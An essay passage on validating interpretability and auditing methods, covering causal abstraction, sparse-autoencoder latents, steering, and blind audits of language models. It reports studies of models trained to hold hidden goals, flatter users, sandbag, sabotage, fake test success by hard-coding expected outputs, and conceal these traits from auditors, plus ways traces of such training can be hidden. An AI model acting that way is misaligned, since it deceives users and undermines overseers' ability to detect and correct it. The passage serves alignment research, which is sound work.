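Some researchers make a larger claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might be "find the two names, detect which one repeats, and answer with the other". Researchers can test such a claim with causal abstraction. They choose a step in the algorithm, such as finding the position of the repeated name, and a map that translates the network's activations into the result of that step. They then replace that result with the one from another sentence, in both the algorithm and the network, and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

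This is a harder test than checking whether a behaviour survives ablation. It would distinguish between the candidates in the two-pathway example, where setting A to 1 gives A the value it would have had with the other input. But a high score is weak evidence if the map is flexible enough.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if there is no limit on the map between them. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can work out the input from the activation and carry out the algorithm itself. Another is, roughly, that every possible output has some activation that produces it, so the map can translate its answer back into an activation that makes the network give that answer. A network can therefore match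 an algorithm that only the map contains.

They also demonstrated the problem in practice. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on the two-name task with randomly initialised language models, and exceeded 80% on a simpler equality task with small random networks. The maps could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the two-name task at all.

Restricting the map to linear functions, as most researchers do, avoids this result. But a linear map may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Linear maps can still produce false findings, too. DAS uses one, and it found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

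They found that the map needed for a perfect match becomes simpler as training progresses, which suggests a partial remedy. A match that needs an elaborate map deserves little trust, as does a reading of a Beatles sleeve that needs a long key. A researcher could therefore fit maps of the same limited complexity to the trained network and to a set of random ones, and treat only the trained network's advantage as evidence.

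### Steering with coffee, tennis and pigeons

Ronge and colleagues also steered the latents they studied in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked well with a layer 18 latent that responds to coffee words in several languages. Given "My favorite drink is", the model normally named a margarita, but with a steering coefficient of 2 it named coffee. Given a description of a Swedish breakfast item that comes mainly from Brazil, it normally answered "100% Arabica coffee", but with a coefficient of −2 it answered "100% natural" and went on to discuss vitamins. Steering also worked with more abstract latents. One for regret and sadness, at a coefficient of 10, turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a sorrowful one.

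Steering also supported their diagnosis of the latent that responds to "coff". When they suppressed the latent with a coefficient of −20 and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The label "references to coffee" gives no reason to expect this change.

Other results were stranger, because the output did not always match the latent's label. Given "My favorite sport is", the model normally chose baseball. Steering with a tennis latent changed this to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis only at 2. A latent for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8, and by 8 the grammar was beginning to fail. Asked for an example of a bird, the model normally named the hummingbird. A latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed this to the American robin at coefficients of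 2, 5 and 10, and never to the pigeon.

Some of this may be luck. The model chose its words partly at random, and the team fixed the random seed, so each result is a single draw. A slight push can change which sport comes up without making tennis less likely. Measuring the probability of "tennis" at each strength would show whether it rose steadily while soccer was still more likely. Luck is a less likely explanation for the robin, which appeared at three strengths, although all three runs used the same seed.

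Steering worked best in the middle layers of the network. It tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones, so a latent in a late layer might have an accurate label even if steering with it fails.

These cases are hand-picked, but Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern in a safety-critical tool. This seems right for anyone who plans to control a model by steering it. The failures matter less when steering is one test among several, because a test can reveal a bad label only if some labels fail it.

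### One latent through fit, origin and use

Few latents have been tested on all three claims. A latent for Arabic script comes close. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report it in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where it is number 3,450 in a dictionary of 4,096 latents from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. The team calls its case studies "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", so this latent is an example of good evidence, but not of a typical latent.

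The team measured fit by calculating a score for how likely each token was to be Arabic script, rather than relying on anyone's impression of the top passages. They could do this because Arabic script occupies known ranges of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, so activity on a token multiplied the odds that it was Arabic script by more than 3,000. The share of Arabic script was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.

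The latent also misses some Arabic. In a sample of passages, it was inactive on the prefix "al-", which means "the", and another latent responded instead. When the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, this latent usually responds only to the last one. Over 40 million tokens, its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the calculated score. "Arabic script" is a good label for when the latent is active, but several other latents also respond to Arabic script.

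To look for evidence of where the feature came from, Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data from a different random start, then trained another SAE on that model. The most similar latent in the second dictionary also responded to Arabic script, and the two latents' activity had a correlation of 0.91. Luck can't plausibly explain such a close match over 40 million tokens, even after a search through thousands of latents. But both models were trained on the same text, and the case study doesn't include a test of whether a randomised network would yield an Arabic latent too.

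Bricken and colleagues partly filled this gap by also examining the latent's effect on the output. Most of the tokens it made much more likely were Arabic characters or pieces of them. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic script and improved only its predictions of punctuation that other scripts share. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the latent at its highest observed value, and reported that the model's text agreed with the label.

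The SAE's training did not use these effects, so they are independent evidence for the label. They also help show where the feature came from. A network with random output weights would connect Arabic input with Arabic predictions only by chance, so training must have created at least that connection.

The result is easier to trust here because the model has only one layer, so no later layer could compensate for the ablation. It also helps that the direction came from an SAE, which is less likely than DAS to produce a misleading direction of the kind found in GPT-2. An SAE learns from activations that occur in the model, whereas DAS searches for directions that change the output. Removing the latent's disconnected part and repeating the ablation would directly test whether the direction is misleading, but the case study didn't include this test.

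The coffee latent in layer 18 is a more recent comparison. Ronge and colleagues published their tests on a 32-layer model in January 2026. The model is still small by current standards.

| Test | Arabic-script latent | Coffee latent |
|---|---|---|
| Fit: is it active only where the label applies? | Yes for strong activations (98%), less so for weak ones (25%) | Activation rose with closeness to coffee, in hand-written sentences |
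| Fit: is it active wherever the label applies? | Partly (correlation of 0.74) | Partly; it missed some specialist terms |
| Origin: does it recur in a second model? | Yes (correlation of 0.91) | Not run |
| Origin: does it beat randomised networks? | Not run in the case study | Not run |
| Use: does ablation harm the right predictions? | Yes, in the examples shown | Not run |
| Use: does steering agree with the label? | Yes | Yes, in both directions, on a few prompts |

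Unlike the Arabic latent's label, the coffee latent's label was tested for fit against rival labels. Five latents in layer 18 have labels that mention coffee. For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should suit it best, such as "Pinot Noir" for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", and measured all five latents on all the terms. By their combined measure, only two of the five, including the one followed here, responded more strongly than the others to the terms chosen for them. The drinks latent was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".

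The coffee latent's response to Japanese is also indirect evidence that the model learned the feature in training. "Coffee" and its Japanese equivalent share no letters, so a network with random weights would have no basis for treating them alike, and the similarity probably comes from training. The Arabic latent's activations alone are weaker evidence of this, because a simple match on characters could produce them.

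It is less certain that the model uses this latent. Ablating it on ordinary text about coffee would show whether the model's predictions depend on it at its normal strength. If the predictions hardly changed, ablating all five coffee latents together would show whether the other four had made up for its absence.

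## Testing methods where the answer is known

Some records, such as "Rain", contain reversed speech, so a clue hunter could have tested backward listening on recordings whose contents someone else knew. Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 recordings and mixes a reversed sentence into ten of them, and a hunter plays them all backwards without knowing which ten. The hunter's sensitivity is the share of those ten in which they report a message, and their false-positive rate is the share of the other 990 in which they report one. A hunter who reports a message in every recording has a sensitivity of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%, so both figures are needed to judge the method.

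### Why rare targets yield mostly false findings

Say that the hunter has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The hunter finds nine of the ten real messages and reports about 50 that aren't there. Only about 15% of the reports are correct, even though the hunter is right about 95% of the recordings. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and π the share of recordings with a real message, the share of correct reports is

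sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

If the engineer had put messages in 100 of the recordings, the same hunter would have reported 90 real messages and 45 false ones, so 67% of the reports would have been correct.

Real targets are probably much rarer in a search for one kind of latent. If 20 of the 73,728 latents in a dictionary represent deception, a test with the hunter's error rates would pick out 18 of them, along with nearly 3,700 that don't represent deception.

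The likelihood ratio of a positive result is s/f, which is 18 here. A negative result is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of (1 − s)/(1 − f), or about 0.1. Researchers can calculate these ratios for an interpretability method only after testing it on cases where the answer is known.

### Planting features in artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues, who trained the frozen SAEs on a real model, also trained SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. These settings matched the artificial data, whereas nobody knows the right values for a real model. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's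 direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In the simpler setting, every feature was equally common. A design called TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one of them, BatchTopK, finding three out of 3,200.

In the more realistic setting, the most common features were active in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

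A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without the true features, because 3,200 directions offer many ways to choose 20 that add up to roughly the right point. The missing rare features are a particular concern for safety research, since a deception feature may seldom be active in ordinary text. With a sensitivity of 8% and no false positives, failing to find a feature has a likelihood ratio of 0.92, so searching such a dictionary for deception and finding nothing gives almost no evidence about whether the model represents it.

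Korznikov's features occur independently of one another, whereas real concepts tend to occur together and often form hierarchies. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to be active together, and others can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". None of the five SAE designs tested, which didn't include TopK, was perfect. The Matryoshka design came closest to the planted features, even though it reconstructed activations poorly. It was also one of the three designs that did badly in Korznikov's experiment. A recovery rate therefore depends heavily on the artificial data and can't be taken as the sensitivity of SAEs on a real model.

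Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE design that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, though a miss doesn't always mean the method is flawed. Shi and colleagues describe three directions spaced evenly around a circle, which add up to zero. An activation with all three features equally strong is then identical to one with none, so no decoder can tell them apart.

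Artificial data can also test the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to check whether SAEs with higher benchmark scores are closer to the planted features. The check works for sparse probing and two related scores. It presumably can't work for labels, because an invented direction has no meaning to describe.

### Planting a trait in a model

A researcher can choose a small network's weights by hand, as Makelov and colleagues did for their three-unit network with a dormant pathway. The researcher then knows the network's mechanism fully, but such a network does very little. In a large language model, researchers usually plant a behaviour by training. They know what the model does, but not which activations cause that behaviour.

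In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, one gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and one subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the assistant. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 56 models in all.

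In a blind audit, people or AI agents try to find the trait without knowing what it is. For its 2025 auditing study, Anthropic gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated found the goal, even though the model had also learned to conceal it.

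Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described giving the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent solved it 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data contributed most to success. One agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model. The developers had also used this puzzle to improve the agents, so the success rates may be somewhat inflated.

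All four teams had a model with a planted trait, so they could be wrong about what the trait was but not about whether there was one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) contrast this with their own game at the UK AI Security Institute, where they hid two sandbaggers, models that deliberately do badly on tests, among three harmless models. Some of the harmless ones had learned odd habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching into Greek or Arabic mid-reasoning.

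The auditors spent 160 person-hours, mostly reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They suspected the harmless models and cleared one of the sandbagging models, partly because the odd habits looked like signs of something worse. Probes trained to detect deception would have worked somewhat better, but the double negatives also triggered these.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors caught the sandbagger they had earlier cleared. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full performance. Training is therefore an effective way to stop sandbagging, but a less reliable way to detect it, because harmless models sometimes improved too.

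Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got better results with three saboteur models and two harmless ones at Anthropic. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in the company's real audits, then identified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

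The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had also recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost among thousands of transcripts until Bowman read the highest-scoring ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was sabotage. The audit therefore shows that Anthropic's process can catch a careless saboteur using evidence from its behaviour rather than its activations.

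Including harmless models made the test harder and fairer. All five models misbehaved more often than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. An auditor comparing only the three saboteurs with the released version could have identified every saboteur from its scores, but the same comparison would have wrongly flagged the harmless models as saboteurs too.

| Planted trait | Models with it | Models without it | Who searched | Result |
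|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal (2025) | 1 | 0 | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
| The same hidden goal (2025) | 1 | 0 | AI agents | 13% of attempts by one agent, 42% by many together |
| Sandbagging (2025) | 2 | 3 | A human team, in 240 person-hours | One sandbagger caught by the end, but some harmless models still suspected |
| Sabotage (2026) | 3 | 2 | One researcher with an AI agent, in two hours | All five identified |
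| One of 14 behaviours (2026) | 56 | 0 | An AI agent | 22–58% of attempts, depending on the tool |

### Which tools helped

Sheshadri and colleagues gave one AI agent different tools and compared how often it identified a model's hidden behaviour, over 16 attempts per model. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It succeeded 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had the model continue plain text outside its usual chat format, from many openings supplied by another language model.

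SAEs helped little overall. In one favourable case, latents related to AI regulation helped the agent find the model's bias against such laws in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But the agent found the bias in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 with a tool that doesn't look inside the model. In another case, the model faked success on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE gave the agent a useful clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and didn't reach the right hypothesis.

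Steering models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its effort on these false leads.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might make better use of the same tools. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the agent may submit ten guesses about each. Wrong guesses are not penalised, so the success rates measure only sensitivity. An auditor deciding whether a company can release a model also needs to know how often the agent would flag a harmless one.

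### Whether planted traits are too easy to find

A trait that researchers plant in a few hours of training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives good reason to suspect this. The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through models before and after narrow training and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the training, the difference often revealed what the training was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". The researchers also used the difference to steer a model trained on risky financial advice. When they asked that model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

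An AI agent that saw these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. A tool could therefore do well in an audit by detecting traces of narrow training, which a natural trait might not leave.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes the model also learned the planted trait less well. Auditors can also give the harmless models narrow training, as Taylor's team did with the odd habits, so that signs of training no longer distinguish them from the harmful ones. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training method instead and found that it made a large difference. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved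 on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

If planted traits are easier to find, a method's failures on them are more informative than its successes, because a tool that misses an easy target will probably miss a hard one. This doesn't always hold, since planting can also make a trait harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it, so auditors had no reasoning to read.

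Some methods have also found traits that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours. When the company used it to examine Claude Opus 4 before release, it also found that the model tended to drift into talk of "spiritual bliss". Findings like this show that a method can work on more than artificial targets. But nobody knows how many natural traits the agent missed, so researchers still need planted ones to measure sensitivity.

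### Asking the model

McCartney was the best source on whether he was alive, and his interview in *Life* came with evidence that didn't depend on his word. A language model can also answer questions about itself, but it was trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can produce convincing ones whether or not they are true. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model's account of how it wrote a creative text isn't introspection. They do count a model correctly inferring its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, as a minimal example of introspection.

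Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, checked a model's reports about its internal states by planting a known concept in them. He recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for that concept. He then injected the concept by steering the model in that direction, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own writing.

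At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so a "yes" from Opus 4.1 has a likelihood ratio of at least about 7. A "no" has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, which is very weak evidence that nothing was injected. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

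Detecting a change is also easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports similar detection in Qwen and Llama models, with no false alarms in 80 control trials, but the models often named the wrong concept. One frequent wrong answer was "apple". That was also one of the most common answers when a variant of Claude in Lindsey's study reported an injected thought although none had been injected, so "apple" may just be a default guess.

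False alarms can depend on how the researcher asks. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions and asked three open models to name the position or answer "none". On average, the models picked the right position 44–66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When nothing had been injected, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" 97% of the time if the labels were letters in order, but only 13% if they were digits in a shuffled order. The researchers could also suppress reports of real injections by resetting the output of 32 attention heads, so a "no" may mean that the reporting mechanism failed.

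*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no such ability. Across 78,000 measurements, none of eight open models was better than chance at reporting whether Ferrara had altered its computation. The information was available inside them, since simple probes detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the changes. The conflict with the other results may come from the choice of alterations. Zou and colleagues chose the concepts, layers and strengths that had worked best in earlier trials, whereas Ferrara altered several kinds of component during ordinary benchmark questions.

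Training can improve self-reports. One of Ferrara's models, trained to report this kind of alteration, classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs without an error. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With it, an agent identified 59% of the planted behaviours in AuditBench's models, which had learned not to confess them. The next best tool in their comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool, so the add-on's advantage may be small. On a reconstruction of the model from Anthropic's 2025 audit, the add-on brought out 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never brought out the goal that connected them.

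The add-on also describes behaviours the model doesn't have, often ones from the add-on's own training examples. Some kind of sandbagging appeared in 33.0% of its responses on the two sandbaggers from Taylor's game, and in 15.8% on comparable models that don't sandbag. One such response only about doubles the odds that a model is a sandbagger, so an auditor would do better to collect many responses and compare the rate with that of a harmless model trained in a similar way.
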